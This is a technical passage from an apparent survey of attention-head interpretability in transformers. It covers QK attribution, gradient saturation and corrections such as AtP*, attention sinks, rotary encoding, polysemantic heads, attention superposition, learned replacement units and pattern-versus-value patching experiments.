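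Franco and colleagues build the comparison between keys into the ranking step of ACC++. If a signal adds a small amount c_j to the score of each key j, its effect on the weight of key s is approximately

change in weight(s) ≈ weight(s) · (c_s − Σ_j weight(j) · c_j)

The sum is the attention-weighted average of what the signal adds to each key. A signal that adds 5 to every key gets 5 − 5 = 0.

### Suppression and priority

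A head can also attend to A because something lowered B's score. Suppose A scores 0 and B scores 3, which gives A a weight of 0.05. If a pair of features then subtracts 6 from B's score, A's weight rises to 0.95, although A's own score has not changed. The same-set suppression head in Claude 3.5 Haiku works largely this way. Kamath and colleagues can compute the negative contributions at every position but have no automatic way to find the important ones, so somebody has to look through them by hand.

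Competition also lets a head follow a rule of priority. Luger and colleagues point out that a head can implement "attend to A if present, otherwise B" by scoring A's keys higher than B's. If A scores 8, B scores 5 and ten other tokens score 0, A gets a weight of 0.95 and B gets 0.05. In a text without A, B gets 0.94. B's score is 5 in both texts, and QK attribution gives the same list of feature pairs for it, so the list can't explain why B gets so much more weight in the second text. Finding the rule takes at least two prompts, or a comparison of all the keys that matter.

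Nobody knows how common such rules are, and Luger and colleagues list the question as open. They studied only one query-key pair at a time, which would hide any logic that depends on competition.

### Saturation

Many methods estimate a component's importance from a gradient, which measures the effect of a very small change. These estimates are very inaccurate when one key already has nearly all the attention. Suppose the first of two keys scores 6 higher than the second because of two contributions of 3 each. The gradient of the first key's weight is weight × (1 − weight), or about 0.0025 per unit of score.

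| | Weight on the first key | Actual drop | Drop the gradient predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both contributions present | 0.998 | | |
| One removed | 0.953 | 0.045 | 0.007 |
| Both removed | 0.500 | 0.498 | 0.015 |

The gradient underestimates the effect of removing one contribution by a factor of 6, and of removing both by a factor of more than 30. The table also shows that removing either contribution alone has little effect, even when calculated exactly, because the other is enough to hold the attention. A researcher who tests them one at a time could therefore conclude that neither matters.

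Saturation was a practical problem for attribution patching, a fast substitute for ordinary patching. *Attribution Patching* proposed multiplying the change in each activation by the gradient of the output with respect to that activation. This estimates the effect of every possible patch with two forward passes and one backward pass. Nanda estimated that it would be about 30,000 times faster than ordinary patching for each head at each position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL. Nanda meant the method for generating hypotheses, where missing an important component is worse than flagging an unimportant one, and saturated attention causes the method to miss important components.

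Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, confirmed this in the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model. Attribution patching ranked many queries and keys far too low, and a lot of these were cases where the real patch changed the attention weights substantially. Their corrected method, AtP*, recomputes the softmax with the patched query or key and uses the gradient only for what comes after it:

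estimated effect = Σ_k (patched weight(k) − original weight(k)) · g_k

Here g_k is the gradient of the output with respect to the weight on key k. In the two-key example, the expression in parentheses would equal the exact drop for the first key, 0.045 or 0.498. Making this estimate for all queries and keys takes less compute than two forward passes. The estimate still treats the rest of the model as linear, so Kramár and colleagues recommend checking the highest-ranked components with real patches.

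### Later corrections

Integrated gradients, the averaging step in ACC++, averages the gradient over a range that includes scores where the softmax is still sensitive. It assigns each contribution in the example about 0.25. The two add up to the correct total of 0.498, but removing one contribution lowers the weight by only 0.045. ACC++ avoids this mismatch by recomputing the weight after each removal. In *EAP-GP*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) instead average the gradient along a path that avoids saturated regions, and report circuits up to 17.7% more faithful to the model's behavior than those found by existing methods.

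A gradient can also vanish when several keys share the attention. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, write the gradient of the output with respect to the score of key j as

weight(j) · Σ_k weight(k) · (g_j − g_k)

If two positions each have a weight of 0.5 and hold the same information, g_j equals g_k and the result is zero. Lowering either score moves attention to the other copy. Edin and colleagues call this attention self-repair, and found between 65 and 1,200 cases per input on average, depending on the model and dataset. Unlike the hydra effect, it happens inside a single head.

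The GIM method recomputes the softmax during the backward pass with all the scores divided by 2. This spreads the weights over more keys and approximates the effect of changing several scores together. On a standard benchmark for finding circuits, GIM averaged 2.13 on the main faithfulness measure, compared with 1.56 for the best earlier method that the researchers could run on every task.

In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) found, by contrast, that GIM was worse than plain attribution patching at predicting the effect of patching one component at a time on 12 of 13 combinations of model and task. The two results are compatible because GIM is designed to predict the effect of changing several scores together. In the two-key example, 0.045 and 0.498 are correct answers to different questions. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that the right choice depends on what the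 researcher wants to know, and that GIM assumes all the interacting scores change.

Zhang and Wang also argue that local repairs such as AtP* are incomplete, because most of the error comes from the network after the patched component. Their correction adds a second-order term, which accounts for how the gradient changes, and can divide the patch into several steps. With five steps, the error for Llama-3.1-8B on the indirect object task fell from 19.8% to 3.5%.

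The steps matter when attention is saturated. In the two-key example, one second-order correction raises the predicted drop for removing both contributions from 0.015 to only 0.06, whereas five steps give 0.49. Zhang and Wang tested whole heads and MLP components rather than separate queries and keys, and did not include AtP* in their comparison. Their results therefore provide little evidence of how well AtP* handles the softmax, which is the part it recomputes exactly.

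### Attention sinks

A head's attention weights must sum to 1, so it has to attend to something even when no key is relevant. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) reports that most of the attention then usually goes to the first few tokens, whose keys score highly with nearly every query. A position that receives attention this way is called an attention sink.

*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves that some tasks require an attention sink. In these tasks, a head has to act when a trigger appears and do nothing otherwise. Any single-layer softmax model that does this with almost no error must put nearly all its attention on a fixed sink wherever there is no trigger. A model that uses ReLU instead of softmax can do the same without a sink, because ReLU can return zero for every key. The proof covers only single-layer models, but researchers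 have observed similar behavior in larger ones, including a head in Llama 2-7B that switches between active and dormant states.

Attending to the sink has little effect because the head copies almost nothing from it. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) uses this to rewrite a head's output as

output(q) ≈ (1 − weight on the sink) · (output with the sink left out of the softmax)

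The first factor determines how strongly the head writes, while competition among the other tokens determines what it writes.

This changes which contributions a researcher should ignore. Suppose the sink has a score of 5, A has 2 and B has 0, so their weights are 0.95, 0.05 and 0.01. A feature in the query then adds 4 to the scores of both A and B but nothing to the sink's. The weights become 0.24 for the sink, 0.67 for A and 0.09 for B. A still has 7.4 times the weight of B, so someone who compared only those two would dismiss the feature as irrelevant, even though it made the head active. To explain why a head attends to "Sally", a researcher should therefore compare that token's score with the sink's as well as with those of other names.

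Sinks also cause saturation in the other direction. A key that scores 6 below the sink has a weight of 0.002. Raising its score by 6 would increase the weight to 0.5, but the gradient predicts an increase of only 0.015. Gradient methods can therefore miss a feature that would move a dormant head's attention off the sink. An induction head, for example, attends to a match if there is one and otherwise to the first token.

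### Rotary position encoding

GPT-2 adds a vector for each position to the token's embedding, so position is part of the residual stream and features can represent it. Many newer models, including Gemma-2, use rotary position encoding (RoPE) instead. Each head divides its query and key into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. If R_n is the rotation for position n, the score becomes

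score(q, k) = (R_q W_Q x_q)ᵀ (R_k W_K x_k) / √d_head = x_qᵀ (W_Qᵀ R_(k−q) W_K) x_k / √d_head

The two rotations combine into one that depends only on the distance between the tokens. The expression in parentheses replaces W_QK, so the head in effect has a different matrix for every distance.

Suppose a query and a key are both (1, 0) before rotation, and each position adds 30 degrees. Without the square-root scaling, the score is 0.87 if the tokens are adjacent, 0 if they are three positions apart and −1 if they are six apart. The residual vectors are the same in all three cases. Real heads have many pairs of dimensions that rotate at different speeds, so the effect of distance is more complicated.

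Kamath and colleagues note that the residual stream doesn't contain this positional information, though they expect QK attribution to work with all common forms of attention. On a single prompt, a researcher can use the matrix for the actual distance, and the terms still add up to the score. But the coefficient for a pair of features now varies with distance, so the same pair might raise the score of a nearby token and lower that of a distant one. The list of terms has no separate entry for distance. Recomputing the coefficient at several distances would show how much it depends on position.

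For methods based on SVD, a separate matrix for every distance would mean a separate set of singular directions too. Franco and colleagues avoid this by moving the rotation into the token vectors:

x̃_q = W_Q⁺ R_q W_Q x_q and x̃_k = W_K⁺ R_k W_K x_k

The matrix W_Q⁺, the pseudoinverse of W_Q, converts a query into a vector with the same dimension as the residual stream, which W_Q would map back to that query. The score is then x̃_qᵀ W_QK x̃_k / √d_head, with the original W_QK, so one matrix and one SVD are enough for each head. If the head adds constant bias vectors to its queries and keys, as in GPT-2, the same approach absorbs them.

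The result is exact if W_Q and W_K have full rank, meaning that no part of the query or key is redundant. It is also numerically reliable if the matrices are not close to losing full rank, a condition that Franco and colleagues confirmed for GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B. But position still affects the interpretation. If a component writes the same vector at two positions, the transformed vectors differ, so the component may reach the head along different singular directions.

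### Query-key normalization

Some recent models, including OLMo 3 and Qwen 3, also normalize the queries and keys before taking their dot product. This keeps the scores from growing so large during training that the softmax saturates and learning becomes unstable. *Large Language Models Without QK-Normalization* (Tao, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) explains that normalization also removes the effect of the vectors' original lengths. A dot product is the query's length times the key's length times the cosine of the angle between them. Without normalization, a longer query increases the differences between the keys' scores, which usually makes attention sharper. A longer key strengthens the match or mismatch between that token and every query.

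With normalization, a feature's contribution depends on what else is in the query. Suppose two features give a head the query (3, 4). Dividing by its length, 5, gives (0.6, 0.8). If a researcher removes the second feature, the query becomes (3, 0), which normalizes to (1, 0), so the first feature's contribution rises from 0.6 to 1. QK attribution can hold the divisor at its recorded value, as it does for layer normalization, but its terms will then mispredict the effect of removing a feature. Doubling a whole key, which earlier raised the toy head's score from 2 to 4, would not change the score.

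Tao and colleagues tested whether models use these lengths. In models with 190 million parameters, they swapped the lengths of keys between different texts while keeping their directions. The average prediction error rose by 0.188 in the standard model and by only 0.00012 in the normalized one. However, the normalization treated all the heads' keys as one long vector, so the length could still vary from head to head. When the researchers swapped lengths separately for each head, the error rose by 0.77 in the standard model and 0.63 in the normalized one. An analysis therefore has to account for which vector a model normalizes.

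Normalization doesn't remove attention sinks either. Tao and colleagues measured the average attention to the first token in models with 7 billion parameters, over 11 kinds of text. The last column shows what that average would be if every query spread its attention evenly.

| Length of text in tokens | Standard | Query-key normalization | QK-MAP | Even attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 22.5% | 21.1% | 20.5% | 12.7% |
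| 128 | 9.6% | 9.7% | 8.5% | 4.2% |
| 512 | 3.9% | 4.2% | 3.4% | 1.3% |

At 512 tokens, the normalized model gave the first token about three times its even share of attention, slightly more than the standard model did. These averages combine all heads and layers, so they can't show how many heads attend heavily to a sink. The models were also trained on only 20 billion tokens of text.

Tao and colleagues propose an alternative, QK-MAP, which passes the residual vector through sines and cosines before computing the queries and keys. This limits the size of the queries and keys while keeping some information about the vector's length. QK-MAP reduced attention to the first token by 9% to 13% compared with the standard model. But it would make QK attribution harder, because the sine of a sum of features is not the sum of their sines, so the score would no longer split exactly into pairs of features.

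## Heads with several jobs and behaviours spread over several heads

The methods described so far explain one head at a time, which works well if each head does one thing and does it alone. But some heads do several unrelated things, and some behaviours may involve several heads that make little sense separately. In either case, a correct explanation of one head on one prompt may reveal little about how the model works on other text.

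### A head with three behaviors

One early head in Claude 3.5 Haiku helps the model keep track of how long a line of text is. It attends from a line break to the previous line break. When Luger and colleagues looked at ordinary text where this head was active, they found two more behaviors:

- **Years.** The model splits every year from 1000 to 1999 into two tokens, so 1776 becomes "1" and "776". The head attends from the second token to the first.
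- **Long words.** The model also splits long words, such as "interpretability", and the head attends from "ability" back to "interpret".

The three behaviours covered most of the examples. To check that they were also distinct inside the head, the researchers used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The head's queries, keys and outputs each formed separate clusters for the three behaviours. Researchers call a head like this polysemantic.

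Luger and colleagues treat PCA as a source of hypotheses, because the directions with the most variation may not be the ones that affect attention. They have not yet done a stronger test, which would be to build three heads with one behavior each and show that the three together reproduce the original head.

The year example also shows a limit of QK attribution. The attributions pair a feature for the token "1" with a feature for the three-digit ending, which suggests that the head treats all years from 1000 to 1999 alike. But when the researchers tried different years in the same prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. Neither the attention patterns nor the attributions had revealed this cutoff, and its cause is unknown.

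### A head that may have one broad behavior

The second head is one of several that pick the answer to a multiple-choice question. The texts that activated it most contained no such questions, and PCA showed one continuous cloud instead of clusters. Luger and colleagues therefore ran attributions on other kinds of text, including a sentiment classification task and a dialogue between two speakers.

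In each case, the OV circuit copied information from the attended token, much as an induction head does. The keys used features that marked some content as relevant, and the queries used features for being about to produce such content. But the specific features differed from case to case, so the head might have many separate behaviors that happen to look similar, or a single general one.

The researchers passed the "correct answer" feature through the head's key weights and looked for other features that the weights map to a similar direction. They found more features for relevant content, although these were almost at right angles to one another in the residual stream. The query side gave a similar result. When they did the same for the years behavior of the line-width head, they found only features about years.

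Their best guess is that the answer-selection head has one behavior, finding the item the model is about to mention. They are not fully convinced, because they examined only a handful of examples and have no description precise enough to test on every text.

Even if the guess is right, the head may be hard to describe. In the earlier toy example, a head needed a table of rank 2 to make two matches independently. Luger and colleagues suspect that answer selection has a much higher rank. They think behaviors with a rank of 2 to 6 may be manageable, but a behavior with a rank close to the head's maximum would be difficult even to visualize.

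### Why a head can have two jobs without superposition

Neurons in MLP layers are often polysemantic too. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons by using a different combination of neurons for each feature.

A polysemantic neuron always depends on other neurons in this way, because it can write in only one direction. If a neuron is active for both years and long words, it writes the same thing in both cases. Later layers need another neuron to tell the two cases apart, such as one active only for years.

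A head can write in many directions, up to 64 in GPT-2 small. Suppose it writes (1, 0) when it has matched a year and (0, 1) when it has matched a long word. A later component that reads only the first number will respond to years and ignore long words, without help from any other head. Luger and colleagues point out that a head can therefore be polysemantic without superposition, though superposition can also make a head polysemantic. They don't know which is true of the line-width head. If superposition isn't involved, researchers could split the head without looking at other heads.

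### Evidence for attention superposition

In attention superposition, several heads together carry out a behavior that is hard to recognize in any one of them. The table gives a toy example, with the attention weights of three heads on three tokens:

| | Name | Comma | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Head 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Head 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Head 1 + head 2 − head 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

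No head attends only to the name. But if all three read the same kind of information and the third subtracts what the other two add, only information from the name reaches the query position.

The main evidence that real models do something like this comes from Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, a 2025 update on preliminary work at Anthropic. They trained multi-token transcoders, which reproduce the output of an attention layer using features that can move between positions. Each feature f has its own attention pattern, which is a mixture of the original heads' patterns:

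pattern_f(q, k) = Σ_h m_fh · weight_h(q, k)

Training sets the mixing weights m_fh, which are the same for every text and can be negative. If a_f(k) is the feature's activation at position k and d_f is the direction it writes, its contribution at position q is

d_f · Σ_k pattern_f(q, k) · a_f(k)

Jermyn and colleagues then trained a version in which each feature could use only one head. This version usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error. Its features were also harder to interpret and more often attended between seemingly unrelated tokens.

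The researchers say this makes them moderately more confident in attention superposition. Any model should show some gap, because the unrestricted version can do everything the restricted one can. Some of the unrestricted version's features also use combinations that no single head could produce, such as a positive weight on the current token and a negative one on the token before. The researchers don't know what these are for.

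They also looked for behaviors that span several layers. They trained one SAE on the value vectors (each head's W_V x_k) from two layers of an 18-layer model, and compared it with separate SAEs for each layer. At the same error, the joint SAE needed about half as many active features. But information in the residual stream at layer 4 may still be there at layer 10, so heads in the two layers could read the same features for unrelated purposes. That would also let the joint SAE use fewer active features.

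In 2026, Luger and colleagues, also at Anthropic, wrote that they had "no confirmed example in a real LLM" of a behavior that is hard to interpret in any individual head but becomes clear when a few heads are viewed together. The heads that help with line breaks don't qualify, because each can be understood separately. This doesn't contradict the 2025 results, which show that sharing heads makes a layer easier to compress but don't identify a particular hidden behavior.

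### Learning better units

If heads are the wrong units, it may be possible to train better ones. The main attempts differ in what they reproduce and in where their attention patterns come from:

| Method | What training reproduces | Source of the attention pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Attention-output SAE | The output of an attention layer | The original heads |
| Multi-token transcoder | The same output, from the layer's input | Mixtures of the original heads' patterns |
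| Low-rank sparse attention | The same output, from the layer's input | New query and key weights |
| Bilinear dictionary learning | The heads' attention patterns | Selected pairs of learned features |
| QK diagonalization | The heads' attention patterns | Learned features matched one to one |

Attention-output SAEs are the easiest to train. Jermyn and colleagues found that the SAEs' features were broadly interpretable, and that adding them to attribution graphs showed in which layer and at which position attention had acted. This helped less than they expected, because the new features were often easy to guess from the existing graph. Since these SAEs are trained only on the heads' outputs, they can't explain why the heads attended where they did.

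Multi-token transcoders also show where a feature's information came from. In the 18-layer model, one feature attended to items that broke a pattern, such as a few 2s in a long list of 1s. But the transcoder takes the original attention patterns as given, so it doesn't explain how the model recognized the exception.

### Learning new query and key weights

Jermyn and colleagues had first tried to train a replacement layer with many simple heads, each with its own query and key weights. Some of these heads were interpretable, but the team could not solve the training problems. He, Wang and colleagues (2025) made a related approach work in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* by having each unit read one direction and write one direction.

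Each layer of Pythia-160M has 12 heads, and they trained about 6,000 such units per layer. Only the 64 most active units contribute at each position. Each group of 64 units shares the same query and key weights, so a layer has 96 different attention patterns.

The method also works on Llama 3.1 8B. When the model processes "36+62=", three units carry information about the first number to the end of the prompt. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8, so 36 is the only number that fits all three.

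Because the units have their own query and key weights, researchers can split their attention scores into contributions from pairs of features. For example, one induction unit in Pythia copies only the word "you". Its queries use features for the current word, such as "thank", and its keys use features for a "you" token that follows that same word.

But this explains the unit's attention, which may differ from the original model's. Training rewards a unit for reproducing the layer's output, whether or not it attends to the same places as the original heads. When He and colleagues fixed the query and key weights at their original values, the units left 12.4% of the variation in the output unexplained. With learned weights, they left 11.2% or 11.3%. This slightly better fit suggests that some of the attention patterns are different. A researcher should check that a unit and the original heads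 attend to the same token before applying an explanation of the unit to the heads.

In Pythia, He and colleagues also counted how many original heads were needed to supply 90% of each unit's output. About half the units needed one head, a quarter needed two, and the rest needed three or more. This is further evidence that behaviors are spread over several heads, but not that looking at individual heads would miss them. The unit for "you", for instance, came almost equally from two heads that both already looked like induction heads.

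Attention-output SAEs, multi-token transcoders and low-rank sparse attention are also limited because each learned feature or unit writes in only one direction, so they split a broad behaviour such as induction into many narrow ones. Luger and colleagues suggest that treating such a behaviour as a single unit might be better.

It is unclear how large that unit should be. Jermyn and colleagues grouped transcoder features that used nearly the same mixture of heads, and found a smooth range of group sizes. If some behaviours moved a single piece of information and others copied whole words, there should have been many small groups and a few large ones.

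The attention nodes in Neuronpedia's circuit graphs, mentioned earlier, are units from low-rank sparse attention.

### Learning from the attention pattern

The other two methods train on the attention pattern directly. Bilinear dictionary learning uses one dictionary for queries and another for keys, and trains them to reproduce the patterns of all the heads in a layer. The dictionaries don't have to reproduce differences among very low scores, because those differences hardly affect the pattern after the softmax.

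A second stage starts from a table of coefficients, one for every pair of features in every head. With 2,400 features in each dictionary and the 12 heads of a GPT-2 small layer, the table has about 69 million entries. Training then applies a mask that sets as many entries as possible to zero while preserving the attention patterns. Between 25,000 and 51,000 entries remain.

This is the reduction of over 99.9% mentioned earlier. The figure is inflated because at least 80% of the features in the dictionaries were never active, so the mask could remove their pairs without loss. Among the active features, it removed 80% to 90% of the pairs. The method accounts for the attention patterns but not for what the heads copy.

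Jermyn and colleagues tried to make the list of pairs shorter with QK diagonalization. Each query feature can interact with only one key feature, so the score becomes

score(q, k) ≈ Σ_i f_i(q) · g_i(k)

Here f_i(q) is the activation of the i-th query feature and g_i(k) is the activation of its paired key feature. With 50 features active on each side, there are at most 50 terms, compared with 2,500 in QK attribution.

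SVD already gives an exact sum of this form, with up to 64 terms for a head in GPT-2 small, so a learned version is useful mainly if it needs far fewer terms at a time. Jermyn and colleagues could not find a setup that did this and also matched the attention patterns well.

In almost every variation tested, about 1,000 induction features accounted for nearly all of the effect, and adding more features did not help. The remaining features were mostly inactive or canceled one another out. The induction features were often interpretable, with some matching surnames and others matching syllables starting with C or K.

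A problem with the training could explain this failure, but Jermyn and colleagues suspect that simple one-to-one matches can't describe attention with a reasonable number of features. They have since turned to features with several dimensions. Similarly, He and colleagues found that their units did much worse when the queries and keys had fewer dimensions than in the original heads, even with the total number of parameters held constant.

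Franco and Crovella, by contrast, often found that two or three singular directions were enough to explain a single attention score. A head could use a few directions for each score and still need many to cover all the text it processes.

### Splitting the weights across heads

A more recent method splits the model's weights instead of its activations. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, tested it on a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction. They train the pieces so that only a few are needed on any given text. The model must still work when any combination of the others is removed, including combinations chosen to do as much damage as possible.

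A single piece of the query weights can act in every head of a layer. Leaving out the square-root scaling, the attention score of head h becomes

score_h(q, k) = Σ_c Σ_c′ (v_cᵀ x_q) · (u_chᵀ R u_c′h) · (v_c′ᵀ x_k)

Piece c of the query weights reads direction v_c and writes u_ch into the query of head h. Piece c′ does the same for the key. The pair's contribution to the attention score is the product of how strongly each token contains the direction its piece reads and how strongly the two pieces interact in head h. This interaction depends on R, the rotation for the distance between the tokens. Only the interaction varies between heads, so one pair can explain attention in several heads.

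Bushnaq and colleagues found such a pair for attending to recent tokens. Both pieces are active on nearly every token, and they interact most strongly when the tokens are close together. When the researchers removed the query piece, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended strongly to them. Removing other query pieces had no noticeable effect.

The heads seem to read different information from those recent tokens, although the evidence is weak. If they do, the model may use several heads because one could not carry enough information.

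The strongest of these heads puts only about 60% of its attention on the previous token. It also attends to punctuation and line breaks, using the same query piece with a different key piece. It shares each of these behaviors with other heads.

This is good causal evidence that one behavior can extend over several heads. Bushnaq and colleagues don't necessarily count it as superposition, a term they reserve for layers whose computations outnumber the heads used for them. By that definition, the toy heads in the earlier table are not in superposition, because other combinations of the three heads isolate the comma and the period, making three behaviors for three heads.

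The method may not work as well on larger models. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) applied it to one MLP matrix in Gemma-2-2B. A language model was given four examples on which a piece was active and one from another piece, and was asked to find the odd one out. The language model was right 20% of the time, which is no better than guessing.

Cao and colleagues developed an alternative that ties each piece of the weights to a feature in the activations, and it scored 62%. In GPT-2 small, it also recovered pieces for several known parts of the indirect object circuit, including induction and S-inhibition. Their main comparison used one matrix from each of three models, and none was a query or key matrix, so it doesn't show which method better explains where heads attend.

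### Training a model to use fewer connections

Instead of looking for better units in an existing model, researchers can change the model so that its heads are easier to study. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* does this by adding a gate to every query-key pair. The gate is open with probability

P(open) = 1 / (1 + exp(−query · key))

If the gate for a position is closed, the head copies nothing from that position, whatever its softmax weight. Further training reduces the expected number of open gates while keeping the average prediction error close to a target. When the error rises above the target, the training procedure puts less emphasis on closing gates.

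In the attribution graphs described earlier, the retrained GPT-2 needed 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer query-key pairs than the ordinary model to account for 90% of an edge. On a task involving copying a string of letters, 9 heads explained 90% of the retrained model's behavior, compared with 61 in the ordinary model. The method also worked on OLMo-7B, which kept 0.44% of its connections and most of its performance on standard benchmarks.

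The remaining attention patterns still need an explanation, but there are few enough that a researcher can run QK attribution on a handful of pairs instead of hundreds.

The gates also make the size of each score matter, whereas in an ordinary head only the differences between scores do. Suppose two keys have scores of 5 and 3, again without the square-root scaling. Their weights are 0.88 and 0.12, and their gates are open with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.95. If a feature lowers both scores by 6, the weights stay the same, but the probabilities fall to 0.27 and 0.05. The feature would not change the relative attention to these two keys in the original model, but in the retrained one it leaves both gates usually closed.

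A head in the retrained model can therefore stay inactive without an attention sink. In the retrained GPT-2, attention to the first token was close to zero from the sixth layer on, but it stayed high in the ordinary model.

### Whether the findings apply to the original model

To see how much retraining had changed the way GPT-2 works, the researchers compared the most important heads for two tasks, including indirect object identification, before and after retraining. About 40% to 50% of the heads were the same. This is probably well above chance, since two random sets of 20 heads out of 144 would share about 14% on average.

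The agreement was much weaker for individual connections. When each retrained head's active connections were compared with the original head's strongest ones, only 5% to 10% matched, compared with 2% to 5% for randomly paired heads. Even when the same head is important in both models, it may attend to different tokens.

The paper doesn't regard this as a failure, because it aims to produce a simpler model rather than preserve the original circuit. If developers deploy the retrained model, explanations of it apply directly to the model in use. If they keep the original, a circuit found in the retrained model is only a hypothesis about the original, and they would need to test it by patching the same heads there.

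Low-rank sparse attention has a milder form of the same problem. Its units approximate the original model one layer at a time, so they can't reorganize the computation as much as a model that only has to preserve the final predictions. The pieces found by Bushnaq and colleagues are even closer to the original model, because they add up to its weights when combined with a correction term.

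## Experiments that separate where a head looks from what it copies

An explanation of why a head attends to a token doesn't show how much that attention matters to the model's answer. When a changed prompt leads to a different answer, a head may be attending to different tokens, or copying different information from the same tokens. Researchers can tell these cases apart by combining the attention pattern from one run with the copied content from another.

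### Three parts of a change

Take two prompts whose positions line up, such as two instructions that differ in one word. Call their runs the original and the donor. At one query position, write a_k for the head's attention weight on position k, and v_k for W_OV x_k, the content it would copy from there. If Δ stands for the donor's number minus the original's, the head's output changes by exactly

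Δoutput = Σ_k Δa_k v_k + Σ_k a_k Δv_k + Σ_k Δa_k Δv_k

The first sum is the effect of changing the pattern while keeping the old values, and the second is the effect of changing the values while keeping the old pattern. The third is a cross term, which is nonzero only when both change.

Suppose a head reads two tokens, and its output is a single number that it adds to the logit of one answer:

| | Weights | Values | Output |
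|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9, 0.1 | 2, 4 | 2.2 |
| Donor pattern, original values | 0.2, 0.8 | 2, 4 | 3.6 |
| Original pattern, donor values | 0.9, 0.1 | 3, 10 | 3.7 |
| Donor | 0.2, 0.8 | 3, 10 | 8.6 |

The output rises by 6.4 in total. The pattern alone contributes 1.4, the values alone contribute 1.5, and the cross term is 3.5. The cross term is large because the second token's value rises from 4 to 10, but the original pattern puts very little weight on that token.

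So the question "how much of the change is due to attention?" can have two correct answers. Giving the original run the donor's pattern produces 1.4 of the 6.4 change, or 22%. Giving the donor run the original's pattern removes 4.9, or 77%, and the difference between the two results is the cross term.

In real models the cross term is often too large to ignore. *ICL-R* (2026) measures how a multimodal model's heads respond to worked examples added to the prompt. The examples add new tokens, so the split has a fourth term. On average, the change in pattern made up 29.2% of the terms' combined size, the change in values 25.7%, the new tokens 25.1% and the cross term 20.0%. These figures compare the sizes of vectors, and a large vector may have little effect on the answer.

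The cross term can also be measured at the model's output. *Exact Finite Attention Responses From RoPE Derivatives* (2026) edited only the keys, only the values, or both, in 256 spans of text. The effect of the joint edit differed from the sum of the separate effects, because moving attention changed how much the value edit affected the output.

### What each intervention can show

The usual experiments each replace a different part of this calculation:

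| Intervention | Weights | Values | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern patch | Donor | Original | Whether the change of pattern is sufficient |
| Redirection | Set by hand | Original | Whether this head's attention can control the answer |
| Key or query swap | Recomputed with one side from the donor | Original | Whether a change on that side of the match is sufficient |
| Value swap | Original | Donor | Whether the change of content is sufficient |
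| Frozen pattern | Original | Free to change | Whether the change of pattern is necessary |
| Whole-output patch | Donor | Donor | Whether the head matters by either route |

An intervention is evidence of sufficiency if it produces the donor's answer in the original run. It is evidence of necessity if it stops a change that would otherwise have happened. Redirection is weaker evidence about normal behavior, because the model may never produce the attention pattern the researcher imposes.

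For a single head, freezing the pattern and swapping the values can give the same output, 3.7 in the example. But the value swap measures how far 3.7 is from the original 2.2, while freezing measures how far it falls short of 8.6.

Whole-output patching gives 8.6 and can't separate the two routes. *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026) shows this in two looped transformers, which apply the same layers several times. The researchers chose pairs of prompts for which a pattern patch and an output patch should lead to different answers. The pattern patch made the model read the donor's position but report the original content there in 77.8% of cases in one model and 71.1% in the other. The output patch produced the donor's answer in 80.9% and 93.8% of cases, respectively.

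Many studies nevertheless patch the whole attention output, because they only need to find where something happens. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026), for example, patches the attention output of each layer to find where a changed instruction first affects a robot's actions. *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) patches more narrowly, replacing one token's keys and values but keeping the queries. This isolates a route between two positions, but because the keys and values are replaced together, it doesn't separate where a head looks from what it copies.

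Ablation has the same limitation. In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026), vision-language models had to choose between the color shown in a picture and the object's usual color. A few heads in late layers wrote the pictured color, which was among their top 20 tokens in over 80% of examples. Most of the other heads the researchers identified almost never did, although ablating them changed the answer. They probably help direct other heads, but ablation alone can't show whether they do so through their attention or through what they copy.

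Freezing attention patterns helps researchers test whether an upstream change has its effect through those patterns. In *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), patches that replaced the whole state at a position lost 10% of their effect when later attention patterns were frozen, while patches along a direction trained to change the answer lost 39%. A later section covers studies that freeze attention while steering refusal.

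### A robot instruction that works through keys

In *Beyond Linear Decodability*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) swapped the keys and the values separately in Motus, a world action model, which predicts future video and uses it to control a robot. The video positions in Motus supply the queries, and the words of the instruction supply the keys and values.

The researchers wrote 87 sets of instructions for which the robot's view was identical and only one word differed. The model responded reliably to the difference in just six sets, all of them about spatial relations or which arm to use. They tested these in both directions with three random seeds, which made 36 cases. If x is the sequence of movements after a swap, x_o the original sequence and x_d the donor's, their score is

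score = (x − x_o) · (x_d − x_o) / |x_d − x_o|²

A score of 0 matches the original along the line between the two sequences, and a score of 1 matches the donor.

Motus refines its video and actions over 20 steps, and nearly all of the instruction's effect entered in the first. The swaps below were made in that step, in the ten layers with the most effect:

| Taken from the donor instruction | Score | Switches to the donor's behavior |
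|---|---|---|
| All keys | 0.875 | 28 of 36 |
| All values | About 0 | 0 of 36 |
| Key of the one differing word | 0.844 | 27 of 36 |
| Keys of the 47 tokens before it | 0.041 | Not given |

The value swap failed even when the researchers applied it at every layer and step. A weak intervention doesn't explain this, because the value swap changed the heads' output vector by 18.6% of its length, almost as much as the key swap did (19.3%). Swapping the keys of the 47 shared tokens changed the vector more than swapping the key of the differing word, but had almost no effect on the robot.

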